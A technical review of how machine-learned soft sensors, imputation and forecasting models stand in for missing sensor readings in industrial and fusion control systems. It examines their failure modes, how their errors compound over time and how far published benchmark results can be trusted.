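# Reliability and safety of AI predictions that replace sensor readings in industrial control systems

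## Measurements in industrial control and the models that stand in for them

An industrial control system consists of the instruments, computers and machinery that keep a physical process, such as a boiler, chemical reactor or sewage works, running the way its operators want. Engineers call the process the plant. Control depends on measurements of the plant, such as temperatures, pressures, flow rates and the chemical make-up of a stream. At any moment some of those measurements are missing, and some quantities have no instrument at all. Plants have long filled these gaps with calculated values, and a growing share of those values now comes from models trained on the plant's own past data. A model output that stands in for a sensor reading is a substituted value. Its safety depends on how wrong it can be and how the plant uses it. A two-degree error that hardly matters in a monthly report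 may matter a great deal in a reactor's cooling loop.

### The control loop and the system that guards it

A control loop can keep a tank of water at 60 °C. A sensor, in this case a thermometer in the tank, sends its reading to a controller, usually a small industrial computer. The controller compares the reading with the target, called the set point, and works out how far to open a steam valve, the actuator. Opening the valve warms the water, the thermometer registers the change, and the cycle repeats. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. It also describes nested loops, in which one loop's measurement sets the target for another, so a bad reading can affect equipment far from the sensor that produced it.

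Operators follow all this on screens. Some systems only monitor the plant, with no wiring from the sensors to any actuator, so a person reads the value and decides what to do. A database called the historian stores the readings. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) notes that most learned models of a plant are trained on these readings.

If the thermometer sticks at 55 °C, the controller keeps opening the steam valve, even though every other part of the loop is working correctly. Where the result could hurt people or wreck equipment, plants add a safety instrumented system, which has separate sensors, logic and actuators used only to bring the process to a safe state when it passes a preset limit. NIST describes these systems as often independent of ordinary control, so that a failure in the control loop does not also disable the protection. Older designs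 did not connect the two systems, but some newer ones let them exchange data.

A safety system can easily lose its independence from the ordinary control loop when a model's estimate replaces a sensor reading. If the model estimates a tank's temperature from the loop's other instruments, faults in those instruments also affect the estimate. If the safety system then uses that estimate, a single fault can affect both systems.

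### Why readings go missing

A gap is a period with no usable reading. Gaps occur when instruments break, when technicians remove sensors for cleaning or calibration, and when networks drop data. They can also occur when instruments foul. A probe coated in sludge keeps sending readings, so the gap begins only when someone judges them unusable. Until then, the bad readings are accepted as good ones.

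Simethy, Ortiz-Arroyo and Durdevic (2025), in *STDiff*, found that data from wastewater plants often go missing in long continuous stretches. In the raw record of one plant, Avedøre, each of the thirteen signals they list was missing between 37% and 46% of the time. One of these signals is the oxygen set point, which is a target held by the control system and not a sensor reading, so its gaps probably come from the logging or the network.

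Other readings are available but slow. Plants often measure product quality by sending samples to a laboratory, usually once per eight-hour shift or once a day, according to *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024). A control loop that cycles once a minute runs 1,440 times between daily samples. In some places, no instrument survives or nobody can reach it. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (2025), a review of methods for monitoring machine health, notes that adding a sensor to an old plant may also mean stopping production and redesigning equipment.

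Gaps in sensor data are not spread evenly across good and bad periods of operation. Statisticians write M for the pattern of gaps and X for the complete data, including the values nobody recorded. The gaps are harmless when they have nothing to do with the values, so that P(M | X) = P(M). Data are missing not at random when the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, as when an analyser cuts out at high concentrations. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (Fan, 2025) repeats a list of four patterns from earlier work on chemical plants (sensor breakdown, process shutdown, breakdown mixed with outliers, and instruments that sample at different rates) and reports that they typically count as missing not at random. This label is more convincing for breakdowns and shutdowns than for different sampling rates, since a laboratory that samples at six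 every morning does so whatever the value is.

*TokaMark* (2026) is a fusion research benchmark built on records from MAST, a tokamak (a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields). The quantities that describe the plasma's magnetic equilibrium come from a fitting procedure, and about 38–55% of their values are missing. The gaps cluster at the start and end of each experimental run, when the plasma is in transition and the fit may fail to converge. A model trained on these records therefore has the fewest examples from the periods when it would have to replace the fit.

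### Three tasks, sorted by what the model may use

The names for gap-filling methods overlap heavily in the literature, so sorting the methods by the readings a model may take as input is clearer.

A soft sensor, or virtual sensor, estimates the current value of one quantity from the current readings of other sensors. It computes ŷ(t) = F(x₁(t), …, xₙ(t)), where ŷ is the estimate and the x's are the readings. The model can run without past measurements of the estimated quantity, but learning F from data requires them. *Multimodal Super-Resolution* (2024) describes an example from fusion research. Thomson scattering, a laser technique that measures the temperature and density of a plasma's electrons, takes readings too rarely to follow rapid events. The researchers trained a neural network, Diag2Diag, to reconstruct the Thomson signal from faster instruments, without using Thomson measurements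 as inputs.

A forecast uses only past readings: ŷ(t) = F(y(t−1), y(t−2), …), with the past of other signals added if they help. General-purpose forecasting models, pre-trained on many kinds of time series, work this way. *A Scalable Multi-Task Model for Virtual Sensors* (2026), from researchers at Volkswagen and the Technical University of Munich, points out that these models need the target signal's own past, so they cannot estimate a quantity that has no sensor.

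Imputation fills gaps in recorded data and can often use readings from both sides of a gap. For example, a tank's temperature at three o'clock is fairly easy to estimate from readings at two and four. A controller that needs the value at three o'clock does not yet have the four o'clock reading, so a method that relies on later readings cannot work in a live control loop, even if it is accurate on recorded data.

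In *TSGuard*, Hocine, Senthilkumar and colleagues (2026) tested PriSTI, a published imputation model, on air-quality records from Beijing. Its mean absolute error was 9.03 when it could use readings from after each gap, and 75.23 when they hid everything later than the moment of the estimate. They did not retrain the model, so much of the increase probably comes from running it under conditions it was not trained for. Two methods that use only past and present readings had errors of 16.13 and 18.16 on the same data, which is likely a better guide to how much the lack of later readings increases error. An engineer who chose a method for live use because of the 9.03 figure would still get close to double that error at best.

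A method's name does not show whether it needs readings from after the gap. Simethy and colleagues call their method imputation, but it steps forward from the last known state, using the control settings and outside conditions at each step, so it does not require later readings.

### Four uses of a substituted value

The least risky use of a substituted value is to fill a gap in the plant's records, because it doesn't move any valves and an engineer who finds a mistake can correct it later. The Avedøre data are a natural candidate, since two-fifths of the entries are missing, which makes the record hard to analyse. However, another model trained on the completed record can learn its mistakes. According to Lawrence and colleagues, developers of soft sensors more often delete the incomplete rows. This avoids invented data, but where gaps coincide with abnormal operation, it also removes examples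 of abnormal operation from the training set.

The next use of these models is to inform a person. *Approximated Orthogonal Projection Unit* (2024), a paper on training neural networks, uses data from a refinery's debutanizer, a distillation column whose operators want as little butane as possible in the bottom stream. The gas chromatograph that measures the butane is on another column downstream, so its result arrives late. A soft sensor can give the operators an estimate in the meantime. They can distrust the estimate, look at other readings, and compare it with the chromatograph's result when that arrives.

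A substituted value can also drive a controller directly. The same paper describes a sulfur recovery unit, which removes pollutants from acid gas before the plant releases it. A closed-loop algorithm adjusts one of the air flows according to the composition of the tail gas, and soft sensors for hydrogen sulfide and sulfur dioxide can estimate that composition. An error in an estimate changes the air flow before anyone has checked it, and this in turn changes the gas that the soft sensors measure next.

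Lawrence and colleagues describe a sequence in which engineers validate the model on held-out data, install it in the control system, and compare it with laboratory results for a time. They use it as the measuring device in a loop only after it has given consistently reasonable results. Engineers also have to check more than average accuracy. *Data-Based Design of Multi-Model Inferential Sensors* (2023) considers soft sensors made of several linear models, each covering part of the plant's range. The estimate can jump when the sensor switches from one model to another, and the jump may destabilise the controller even though each model is accurate within its own part of the range.

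The most serious use of a predicted reading is to trigger or withhold a shutdown. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* lists among the benefits of soft sensors that they can serve as backup when a physical sensor fails, "preventing costly shutdowns". If a boiler's water-level transmitter fails, the cautious response is to shut the boiler down. Running on an estimated level avoids that shutdown but makes the boiler's safety depend on the estimate. An estimate that is too low can lose the plant a day's production for nothing, while one that is too high may let the boiler run dry with people nearby. An average error figure does not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

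### Older estimators and what learning changes

Calculated readings are far older than deep learning. Engineers have used the Kalman filter in control since its publication in 1960. It keeps a running estimate x̂ of the plant's state. It first predicts the new state from the old estimate and the control input u: x̂⁻ = Ax̂ + Bu. It then corrects the prediction using the sensor readings y: x̂ = x̂⁻ + K(y − Cx̂⁻). The matrices A and B describe how the plant evolves, C describes how the state appears in the sensor readings, and the gain K sets how much weight the new reading gets relative to the prediction. K depends on the noise levels the engineer specifies for the plant and sensors. Because the matrices and noise levels are stated explicitly, engineers have a short list of assumptions to check when the filter goes wrong.

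A second approach fits a formula to data. Engineers in the process industries call such a formula an inferential sensor or soft sensor, and *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (2021) cites examples from as early as 1991. Early versions used ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a straight-line relation. Partial least squares later became the main method because it can handle dozens of sensors whose readings rise and fall together. By 2009, when Kadlec, Gabrys and Strandt published *Data-driven Soft Sensors in the Process Industry*, soft sensors had been an established tool for about two decades.

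Neural networks and related models do not require anyone to write down the plant's equations, which helps where the equations are unknown or hold only in steady operation. A single network can also estimate many quantities. The Volkswagen model used records from an electric car with 1,713 signals, and learned to estimate sixteen chosen quantities and select the relevant inputs for each. In older practice, experts chose the inputs by hand and built a separate model for every quantity.

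Less is known about where a purely data-driven model stops working. Lawrence and colleagues observe that a model built on physical laws may hold outside the conditions in which engineers tuned it, while a data-driven one may not hold far beyond its training data. This worry is not new in industry. *Virtual Sensing Technology in Process Industries* (Kano and Fujiwara, 2013) reported a questionnaire on practical problems with soft sensors, which identified changing process conditions, differences between individual pieces of equipment, and reliability. *Multi-task and few-shot learning in virtual flow metering* (2023), which concerns flow estimates that replace a physical meter, notes that soft sensors are most valuable where measurements are scarce, which is also where data-driven models perform worst.

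Published industrial experience is still limited. Lawrence and colleagues reviewed 534 publications on data-driven soft sensors from 2015 to 2023 and found 13 that reported use in a working plant, most of them with older statistical or machine-learning techniques. None of the 87 publications on deep neural networks or the 57 on recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one time step to the next, reported industrial use. Actual use is surely higher, because companies do not publish everything they install and the count stops in 2023.

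## How learned models fill a gap in sensor data

Suppose the thermometer in the 60 °C tank stops sending readings at 3:00. There are four common ways to supply a temperature for 3:01. The control system can repeat the last reading or insert the tank's long-run average. A window-based model can fill the gap with the curve that best fits the readings from the hours around it. A state-transition model can start from the last reading and calculate, minute by minute, how the steam valve and the inflow of cold water would have changed the temperature. A cross-sensor model can estimate the temperature from other instruments, such as a pressure gauge on the steam line, without using the thermometer's past readings. Each method relies on different information and fails when that information is missing.

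### Simple rules

Holding the last value copies the most recent good reading into every missing slot until readings resume, which produces a flat line. Inserting the mean also produces a flat line, at the sensor's average over past data. Some software inserts zeros, often because nobody chose another method.

A gap can be filled with the signal's mean or by holding the last reading, and the better choice depends on how long the gap has lasted. For a signal whose mean and variance σ² stay constant over time, the expected squared error of the mean is σ², however long the gap. The expected squared error of the held reading, h steps into the gap, is 2σ²(1 − ρ(h)), where ρ(h) is the correlation between readings h steps apart. Holding is therefore better only while ρ(h) is above one half, which may last for hours for the temperature of a large tank and a few seconds for an air flow. Both methods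 become unreliable when the plant changes state during the gap, because neither uses any information about the change.

Holding the last good value is so common that held readings often go unnoticed in the data. In *Wastewater Treatment Plant Data for Nutrient Removal System*, Mohammadi, Rani and colleagues (2024) published two years of readings from the Agtrup plant in Denmark, taken every two minutes. They had already replaced missing, negative and poor-quality readings this way.

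Gupta (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models*, measured how well simple gap-filling rules work when a learned model uses the filled data. The data come from the TokaMark benchmark, which covers 11,573 runs, or shots, of the MAST tokamak. Gupta trained each model once, on only 200 of these shots, and tested on 50, so small differences between models mean little. The task was to predict the plasma current 100 milliseconds ahead from the previous 150 milliseconds of 18 signals. A collapse of that current marks a disruption, in which the plasma dumps its energy into the machine's walls.

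Gupta tested four types of model. XGBoost builds many small decision trees, here from summary statistics of each signal. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads the signals one step at a time. A Transformer weighs all the time steps against one another, and a convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters along each signal. Gupta damaged the test data in six ways: scattered dropouts, dead sensors, the loss of each category of instrument in turn, blocks missing from every channel at once, related instruments failing together, and a gap at the very end of the window. The three filling rules replaced missing values with zeros, the mean or the last value.

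When half of all values were deleted at random and replaced by zeros, the LSTM's error rose by 57% and the Transformer's by 85%. Filling each gap with the last good value instead returned both errors to their level on clean data. This makes sense because, after random deletion, the last good value is rarely more than a few steps old.

A gap at the end of the window was much harder to fill. Filling it with zeros raised the LSTM's error by 212%. Holding the last reading cut the increase to 1.7% when the last 15 milliseconds were missing and to 15% when the last 30 were, but helped less as the gap grew. When the last half of the window was missing, the LSTM's error was 1.88 with the mean inserted and 1.55 with zeros, on a scale where 1.0 is no better than always predicting the average current. Deleting the first 60% of the window did not change the LSTM's error. A sensor that is currently out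 leaves a gap at the end of the record, so the end-of-window figures are the ones that matter for control.

Gupta also counted the test shots on which each model would have raised an alarm before the disruption. The table gives these counts as shares of the 50 shots, first with every sensor working and then with the last quarter of the window missing.

| Model | Sensors working | Gap filled with zeros | Gap filled with the mean | Last value held |
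|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.52 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| CNN | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

The LSTM's 1.00 is doubtful evidence of a recovery, although Gupta treats it as one and concludes that the best filling rule for alarms can be the opposite of the best rule for accuracy. The same model caught only 52% of disruptions with all its sensors working, and a filling rule cannot add information that working sensors did not provide. It seems more likely that the filled values push the predicted current down, so that the alarm sounds on almost any shot. The test could not reveal this because all 50 shots ended in a disruption, so false alarms could not be counted. Gupta also chose the alarm thresholds on the same 50 shots.

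### Window-based models

A window-based model takes a fixed-length slice of the sensor record that contains the gap, along with a mask that marks the missing entries. Researchers train it by hiding known readings and adjusting the network until its reconstructions come close to them. The trained model outputs every missing value in the slice at once. BRITS (2018) runs a recurrent network over the slice in both directions and gives older readings less weight. SAITS (2023) uses attention, the mechanism inside Transformers, to draw on any reading in the slice and on other signals. CSDI (2021) starts from random noise and refines it into a curve that agrees with the visible readings.

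These models work poorly when the gap is as long as the slice. A slice of 192 steps, at one reading every two minutes, covers about six and a half hours, so an eight-hour outage of every sensor leaves some slices empty. The model still outputs a curve. On records from the Avedøre plant, Simethy and colleagues saw CSDI produce a flat line in the middle of a long gap.

Published tests mostly use gaps much shorter than this. *Zeus* (2026), a general-purpose time-series model, uses slices of 192 steps with block gaps of random length, averaging eight steps. Fewer than one gap in 200 is longer than 40 steps. *TS-ICL* (2026), which fills gaps without retraining, removes one or two blocks, each a fifteenth of the slice. *T1* (2026) uses blocks of 24 to 96 steps and attributes its accuracy on them to information from other variables, which makes it partly a cross-sensor model. *Are Time-Indexed Foundation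 Models the Future of Time Series Imputation?* (2025) removes two or four whole days. It also compares against linear interpolation and holding the last value, which many papers leave out. Artificial gaps like these may not resemble real outages.

Window-based models do not always fail on long gaps. In *SPLICE*, Zinflou (2026) hid 91 days of hourly electricity load at a time and gave each model the 365 days before the gap. With load scaled to run from 0 to 1, the average squared error was 0.068 for BRITS, 0.064 for SAITS and 0.252 for CSDI. Zinflou's new method had an error of 0.056, which is not a statistically significant improvement on BRITS or SAITS. On one of the datasets, the best method was to copy the same week from the year before.

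BRITS and SAITS probably held up because a year of history includes the season that the gap covers, and because the models had the temperature, wind and calendar for every missing hour, which electricity use follows closely. Zinflou lists having such side information, or being able to forecast it easily, throughout the gap as a condition for using any of the three methods. A factory sensor has no equivalent of the public weather record unless the plant's other instruments are still working.

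Pre-trained forecasting foundation models use only the readings before the gap and need no retraining for a new signal. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent family of these models. The smaller model, t0-alpha, splits the history into patches of 32 steps and processes each patch together with a mask of its missing entries. It outputs five quantiles for each future step, which give a range as well as a central value. It can forecast up to 1,024 steps in a single pass, or about 34 hours at one reading every two minutes, although the hidden stretches in training were never longer than 512 steps. For longer horizons, it feeds its own forecasts back in as history.

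Meyer and colleagues tested how missing history affects such a model's forecasts. They deleted between 10% and 75% of the history in twelve forecasting tasks, either as scattered points or as blocks meant to imitate sensor outages, and ran two other models, Chronos-2 and TiRex, on the same damaged data. The table gives each model's forecast error as a multiple of its error with the full history, so 1.31 means an error 31% higher.

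| Model | Half missing, scattered | Half missing, blocks | Three quarters missing, scattered | Three quarters missing, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0-alpha | 1.31 | 1.28 | 1.56 | 1.42 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 1.27 | 1.22 |
| TiRex | 1.32 | 1.17 | 1.50 | 1.36 |

Scattered gaps increased error more than blocks of missing points for all three models at every rate of missing data, which the researchers had not expected. They think this is because scattered gaps damage every patch, while blocks leave most patches intact. Chronos-2 lost the least accuracy, partly because it forecast the related series of a dataset together, so readings from one could compensate for gaps in another. The effect also varied widely between series. With three quarters of the points missing, t0-alpha's error was 6.5 times higher on a short series of COVID deaths but hardly changed on fast operational series.

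This result appears to be the reverse of Gupta's, where scattered dropouts were easy to repair and a block at the end was very damaging, but the two tests measure different things. The t0 test puts the gaps in the history and forecasts the period after it, so it measures how past outages affect the accuracy of a later forecast. During a live outage, the gap is the period to forecast, and the history before it may be complete. An engineer choosing a model for live outages would learn more from each model's accuracy at a horizon as long as the outage.

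Current alternatives to t0 include TimesFM-3.0, Granite-PatchTST-FM, Toto-2.0, TiRex-2 and Chronos-2. On GIFT-Eval, a standard forecasting benchmark, their scores run from 0.456 for TimesFM-3.0 to 0.485 for Chronos-2, where 1.0 is the error from repeating the value of one season earlier. The larger t0 model, t0-beta, comes third with 0.474. The best and worst of these scores differ by about 6%, much less than the accuracy lost when half the history is missing, so for a plant with patchy records, how a model handles gaps probably matters more than its rank. Of the five alternatives, only Chronos-2 was in the missing-data test. *SensOFormer* (2026), a foundation model for particle accelerators, is closer to industrial practice. It fills scattered and block gaps in the records of LANSCE, the accelerator at Los Alamos, though with only 15% of the values hidden.

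### State-transition models

A state-transition model is a learned version of the prediction step in a Kalman filter, repeated until the sensor comes back. STDiff, the method of Simethy and colleagues, draws each new state of the plant according to

x̂(k+h) ~ p( · | x̂(k+h−1), u(k+h), w(k+h)).

Here k is the time of the last real reading, h is the number of steps into the gap, u is the control settings, and w is outside conditions such as the inflow. The sign ~ means the new value is drawn at random from the distribution p. The first step starts from the real reading, and each later step starts from the model's previous output, so an error at one step passes into the next.

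STDiff draws each missing state from a diffusion model. During training, the network receives a true next state with random noise mixed in, along with the previous state and the inputs, and learns to estimate the noise. To produce a value, STDiff starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise in each of 1,000 rounds. The result is one plausible next state, and a second run would give a slightly different one. At one reading every two minutes, a day-long gap has 720 missing steps and takes 720,000 rounds, which is acceptable for repairing a record overnight. A live estimate needs 1,000 rounds every two minutes.

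For their main test, Simethy and colleagues hid blocks of the ammonium and phosphate readings in the Agtrup data. STDiff's inputs were the flow of iron salt into the tanks, dissolved oxygen, temperature and wastewater inflow. The four levels of damage are labelled 20% to 50%, but 11.5% of ammonium readings were actually missing at the lowest level and 28.1% at the highest. The table compares STDiff with BRITS, SAITS and Latent ODE, a network that learns a continuous equation for the plant's hidden state and solves it across the gap. The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more.

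| Ammonium | Mean absolute error, 20% level | Mean absolute error, 50% level | Root-mean-square error, 20% level | Root-mean-square error, 50% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STDiff | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Latent ODE | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| BRITS | 0.66 | 2.05 | 11.79 | 23.73 |
| SAITS | 0.69 | 2.25 | 11.93 | 24.51 |

STDiff has the lowest error in every column, but the figures for BRITS and SAITS look strange. When errors follow a bell curve, the root-mean-square error is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error. At the 20% level, it is 3 times the mean absolute error for STDiff and 18 times for BRITS. Only a small number of very large errors can produce a ratio like that.

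The phosphate results have the same pattern. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, phosphate at Agtrup averages 0.68 mg/L, with a standard deviation of 0.70 and a maximum of 6.00. At the 20% level, BRITS has a mean absolute error of 0.63 and a root-mean-square error of 11.36. The largest error must be at least the square of the root-mean-square error divided by the mean absolute error, which is more than 200. If the errors are in mg/L, BRITS was therefore wrong at least once by more than 30 times the highest phosphate reading in two years of data. Errors of that size on 0.3% of the points would account for both figures if BRITS was almost exactly right everywhere else. If the errors are in standard deviations instead, the largest is still far larger than the highest reading, which is 7.6 standard deviations above the mean.

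Always inserting the average would give a root-mean-square error of about 0.7 on phosphate, one sixteenth of that of BRITS or SAITS. Unstable training or a fault in scaling the data seems a more likely cause of the poor results than the loss of context in long gaps, which is the explanation Simethy and colleagues give. A model without context usually predicts a flat line near the average, as CSDI did at Avedøre, and such a line could not produce an error of 206. In Zinflou's tests, TimesNet, another window-based model, also had a very large error, 6.66 on a dataset whose values ran from 0 to 1. Zinflou attributed this to training a large network on too little data.

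The rare huge errors could account for nearly all of BRITS's average error, in which case its ordinary errors may be as small as STDiff's or smaller. The paper doesn't report a median error, which would settle this. A simple range check would have rejected a phosphate value of 200 mg/L, so a plant could easily catch these particular failures. The comparison with Latent ODE is more useful because Latent ODE's errors are of a plausible size. STDiff's average error on ammonium is less than a third of Latent ODE's at the lowest level and less than half at the highest.

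The test includes no simple baseline, such as filling the gap with the mean or holding the last value. This matters because the published Agtrup data already contain held values wherever a reading was bad. Where a hidden block covers such a stretch, the "true" values are a flat line, and a model that has learned to output flat lines scores well there. Nobody has published how much of the record this affects.

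STDiff's main practical requirement is knowing the control settings and outside conditions throughout the gap. The control system can log some of these even when a sensor is dead, but others are measurements. Dissolved oxygen at Agtrup, for example, comes from a probe in the same tank as the ammonium sensor, and a network fault could take out both. In the Agtrup test the inputs were missing only 5% to 14% of the time, about half as often as the ammonium and phosphate, but in the Avedøre record the inflow was missing more often than the ammonium. For long gaps in the inputs, Simethy and colleagues suggest filling them with a simple method such as holding the last value, or running a version of the model that uses only the last valid state. With the first option, the quality of STDiff's predictions again depends on a simple rule.

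The model also needs the right inputs, correctly aligned in time. STDiff assumes that the last state and the current inputs contain everything that determines the next state, and its developers note that this can miss actuator delays and slow seasonal changes. The Agtrup data also record which of two tanks is receiving the wastewater, which surely affects the ammonium in tank 1, but STDiff does not take this signal as an input. Meyer and colleagues gave t0-alpha the grid operator's forecasts of demand and of solar and wind output to predict German electricity prices. The forecasts cut the error by 51%, but shifting them by 16 hours roughly doubled the error. Data in a plant historian may contain clock errors or logging delays, which would similarly reduce the accuracy of a model that depends on valve positions.

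The second test used the Avedøre data, where the gaps are real and nobody knows the true values, so Simethy and colleagues plotted the filled curves and judged them by eye. STDiff kept the sharp spikes of nitrous oxide, a gas that forms during treatment, while BRITS and SAITS smoothed them away and Latent ODE drifted. But a spike that STDiff puts in a gap is a random draw, so it shows only that spikes happen in such conditions, not that one happened at that moment. Realistic spikes are better than a smooth line for a year-end estimate of emissions, but they could badly mislead an operator deciding whether to act on a spike at 4 p.m. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026), a later paper from the same group, applies data-driven models to operators' decisions, with the model running forward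 without new measurements to correct it.

### Models that map other sensors to the missing one

A cross-sensor model is a soft sensor that replaces a failed instrument's readings with estimates based on other instruments. It does not use its own earlier outputs, so the length of the gap matters less than it does for a state-transition model. It stops working when the other instruments also fail or when their relationship to the failed one changes.

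Diag2Diag, the fusion model from *Multimodal Super-Resolution*, reconstructs Thomson scattering readings at many positions in the plasma of the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. The Thomson scattering laser takes up to 200 measurements a second. The model's inputs come from five other instruments. Three of them take between 500,000 and 2 million measurements a second: an interferometer that measures density, a microwave receiver that detects emission from the electrons, and magnetic probes that measure the field around the plasma. The other two are slower and measure the ions and the internal magnetic field. The researchers hold each one's last value between readings.

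For *Machine Learning-Based Multimodal Super-Resolution*, Jalalvand, Kim and colleagues picked 4,000 runs of the machine between 2017 and 2022. For each moment when the Thomson laser fired, they paired its measurement with the latest readings from the other instruments, which gave about 135,000 training examples. The network has no memory, so they added the first and second derivatives of the interferometer and microwave signals to capture how fast those signals were changing. On test data the output had an R² of 0.92, so it accounted for 92% of the variation in the Thomson measurements. After training, the network can run on the fast signals at any moment, which they report raises the rate to one million estimates a second.

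Checking those in-between estimates is difficult because the laser did not fire at those moments. The researchers used edge localized modes, bursts in which the edge of the plasma throws out energy within about a millisecond and then recovers. In one run these bursts repeated more than 20 times under nearly identical conditions. The laser caught each burst at a different stage, so overlaying the readings showed how a typical burst develops from start to finish. Diag2Diag's estimate for a single burst followed that pattern and matched the few laser readings from the burst itself. The estimates also matched readings taken in "bunch mode", in which the lasers fire several pulses in quick succession before cooling down.

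These are good checks of whether the network can fill in between laser shots, but the laser was working in all of them, and they differ from a sensor failure in three ways. The researchers chose only runs with complete data from the key instruments, so the network has no examples from runs in which a failure affected several of them. The bursts in the main check were also unusually regular. *Multimodal Super-Resolution* notes that in a typical run the plasma keeps changing and the bursts are irregular, so the overlay method does not work in the conditions where a replacement would be most useful. Finally, when the laser is out for weeks, there are no new measurements to check whether the network is still right.

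The claims made for Diag2Diag go further than these checks. The US Department of Energy's *Filling in the Gaps* (2026) calls it a "fail safe" and says it ensures that fusion devices can keep operating safely when sensors fail, but the same page calls the study "proof-of-concept evidence". In their conference summary, Jalalvand and colleagues more cautiously describe the recovered values as accurate enough for physics interpretation. A control system acts on a value within milliseconds, so it cannot discard an odd result as a physicist studying a past run can. In the Andlinger Center's *New AI enhances the view inside fusion energy systems* (2025), Jalalvand points out that a sensor failure in today's experimental machines causes lost time at worst, whereas a power station would have to run without interruption. A replacement sensor in a power station would therefore need stronger evidence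 that it is reliable.

Any cross-sensor model is vulnerable to faults that affect both its inputs and the sensor it replaces. Gupta found that on MAST the interferometer and a detector of light from the plasma's edge depend on the same trigger. When the trigger fires late, both signals are missing from the start of the shot. Diag2Diag also uses an interferometer as an input, so an engineer planning to use such a model would need to trace the triggers, power supplies and networks that its inputs share with the sensor it replaces.

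In at least one real sensor failure, operators substituted calculated values without using a neural network. In the last year of Alcator C-Mod, a tokamak at MIT, the coil that measured the plasma current failed. The operators instead calculated the current from other magnetic sensors using Ampère's law, which relates the current to the magnetic field around it. Gupta reports that the machine's disruption predictor caught as many disruptions as before. Because Ampère's law holds in every plasma, this calculation works even in plasmas that the machine has never produced, as long as the remaining sensors work. The relation that Diag2Diag learned has only been shown to hold in plasmas like those in its 4,000 runs.

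## How errors grow while a plant runs on predictions

While a sensor works, each new reading removes most of the error that has built up since the last one. A model that replaces the sensor gets no such correction. Depending mainly on the plant, its error may level off at a harmless size or double every few hours.

### The error equation

Let x(k) be the true state of the plant at step k, such as a tank's temperature in degrees above or below the set point. Suppose it changes according to

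x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·u(k) + w.

Here u is the control action, such as the opening of a steam valve, and b is the effect of one unit of it. The number a is the share of the present deviation that remains one step later if nobody acts. The last term, w, is a disturbance, such as a cold draught over the tank. Now let a model replace the thermometer. It has the right a and b but leaves out w:

x̂(k+1) = a·x̂(k) + b·u(k).

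The error is e(k) = x(k) − x̂(k), and subtracting the second equation from the first gives

e(k+1) = a·e(k) + w.

The control action cancels out of the error between the true state and the estimate because it moves both by the same amount. The controller can therefore hold the estimate on target while the true state moves away. Retuning the controller won't help, because the error never appears in its input. With a working sensor, the controller could set u = −K·x(k), and the plant's equation would become x(k+1) = (a − bK)·x(k) + w. If a = 1 and bK = 0.5, a constant disturbance w pushes the state 2w from the target and no further.

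If the estimate starts out correct and w is constant, the error after k steps is w·(1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ⁻¹). The last column of the table covers the case where the sensor's final reading was already wrong when it failed.

| a | Example | Error after 24 steps | Error after 48 steps | Share of a starting error left after 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Heated water tank | 9.2w | 9.9w | 8% |
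| 1 | Tank emptied by a pump | 24w | 48w | 100% |
| 1.1 | Runaway reaction | 88.5w | 960w | 985% |

If a draught makes the water in the heated tank colder than the estimate, the water also loses heat more slowly, which offsets part of the error. With hourly steps and an unmodelled loss of 0.5 °C an hour, the estimate is 4.6 °C too high after a day and never more than 5 °C too high.

A tank emptied by a pump has no such tendency, because a higher level does not make the pump run faster. Every error stays and the next one adds to it. (A tank that drains through an open pipe does correct itself, since deeper water flows out faster.)

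The factor a by which a temperature error is multiplied each hour can exceed 1 in a reaction that gives off heat. Warmer contents react faster and release more heat, so if the cooling cannot keep up, one extra degree can become 1.1 extra degrees an hour later. At that rate, an unmodelled drift of 0.5 °C an hour produces an error of 44 °C after a day. The real error might well be larger, because reaction rates usually rise faster than linearly with temperature.

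A disturbance that stays constant for a day is realistic. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026), a paper on keeping soft sensors accurate, lists sensor drift, feedstock changes, maintenance and new control policies as causes of bias, and notes that the sampling, laboratory work and retraining needed to remove it may take hours or days.

The cancellation also requires the model to have the right a and b. If it uses â and b̂ instead, the error follows e(k+1) = a·e(k) + (a − â)·x̂(k) + (b − b̂)·u(k) + w. While the controller holds the estimate at a steady set point, the two new terms are nearly constant and act like an offset added to w. They change when the operators move the set point, so a model that drifts slowly at one operating point may drift quickly at another.

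Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, found the same pattern in neural networks trained on simulated systems. When the system was stable, the equivalent of *a* below 1, the error rose briefly and then levelled off. When it was unstable, the error grew too fast to plot. In their default set-up, the control actions had a different random effect in every run, so the network could not learn *b*. Setting all the actions to zero cut the error about a hundredfold.

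### A tank with a calculated level

A water tank has a floor area of 10 square metres and a pump at its outlet. Its level sensor fails, and a model takes over, adding the inflow and subtracting the outflow every hour:

level(k+1) = level(k) + (inflow − outflow) / 10.

The true inflow is 50 cubic metres an hour, but the meter reads 49, an error of 2%. The controller sets the pump to 49 to keep the calculated level on target. One cubic metre an hour stays in the tank, so the true level rises by 0.1 metre an hour while the operators' display stays at the target. If the tank has 1 metre of spare height, it overflows after 10 hours, and a high-level alarm that uses the calculated level never sounds. If the meter had read 51, the tank would have slowly emptied instead.

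The model's equation is exactly right here, and the error comes from the inflow meter, so a more sophisticated model of the tank would not help. While the level sensor worked, the meter's error was harmless because the controller could detect the rising level and speed up the pump. An instrument that is accurate enough when the level sensor works may not be accurate enough to replace it.

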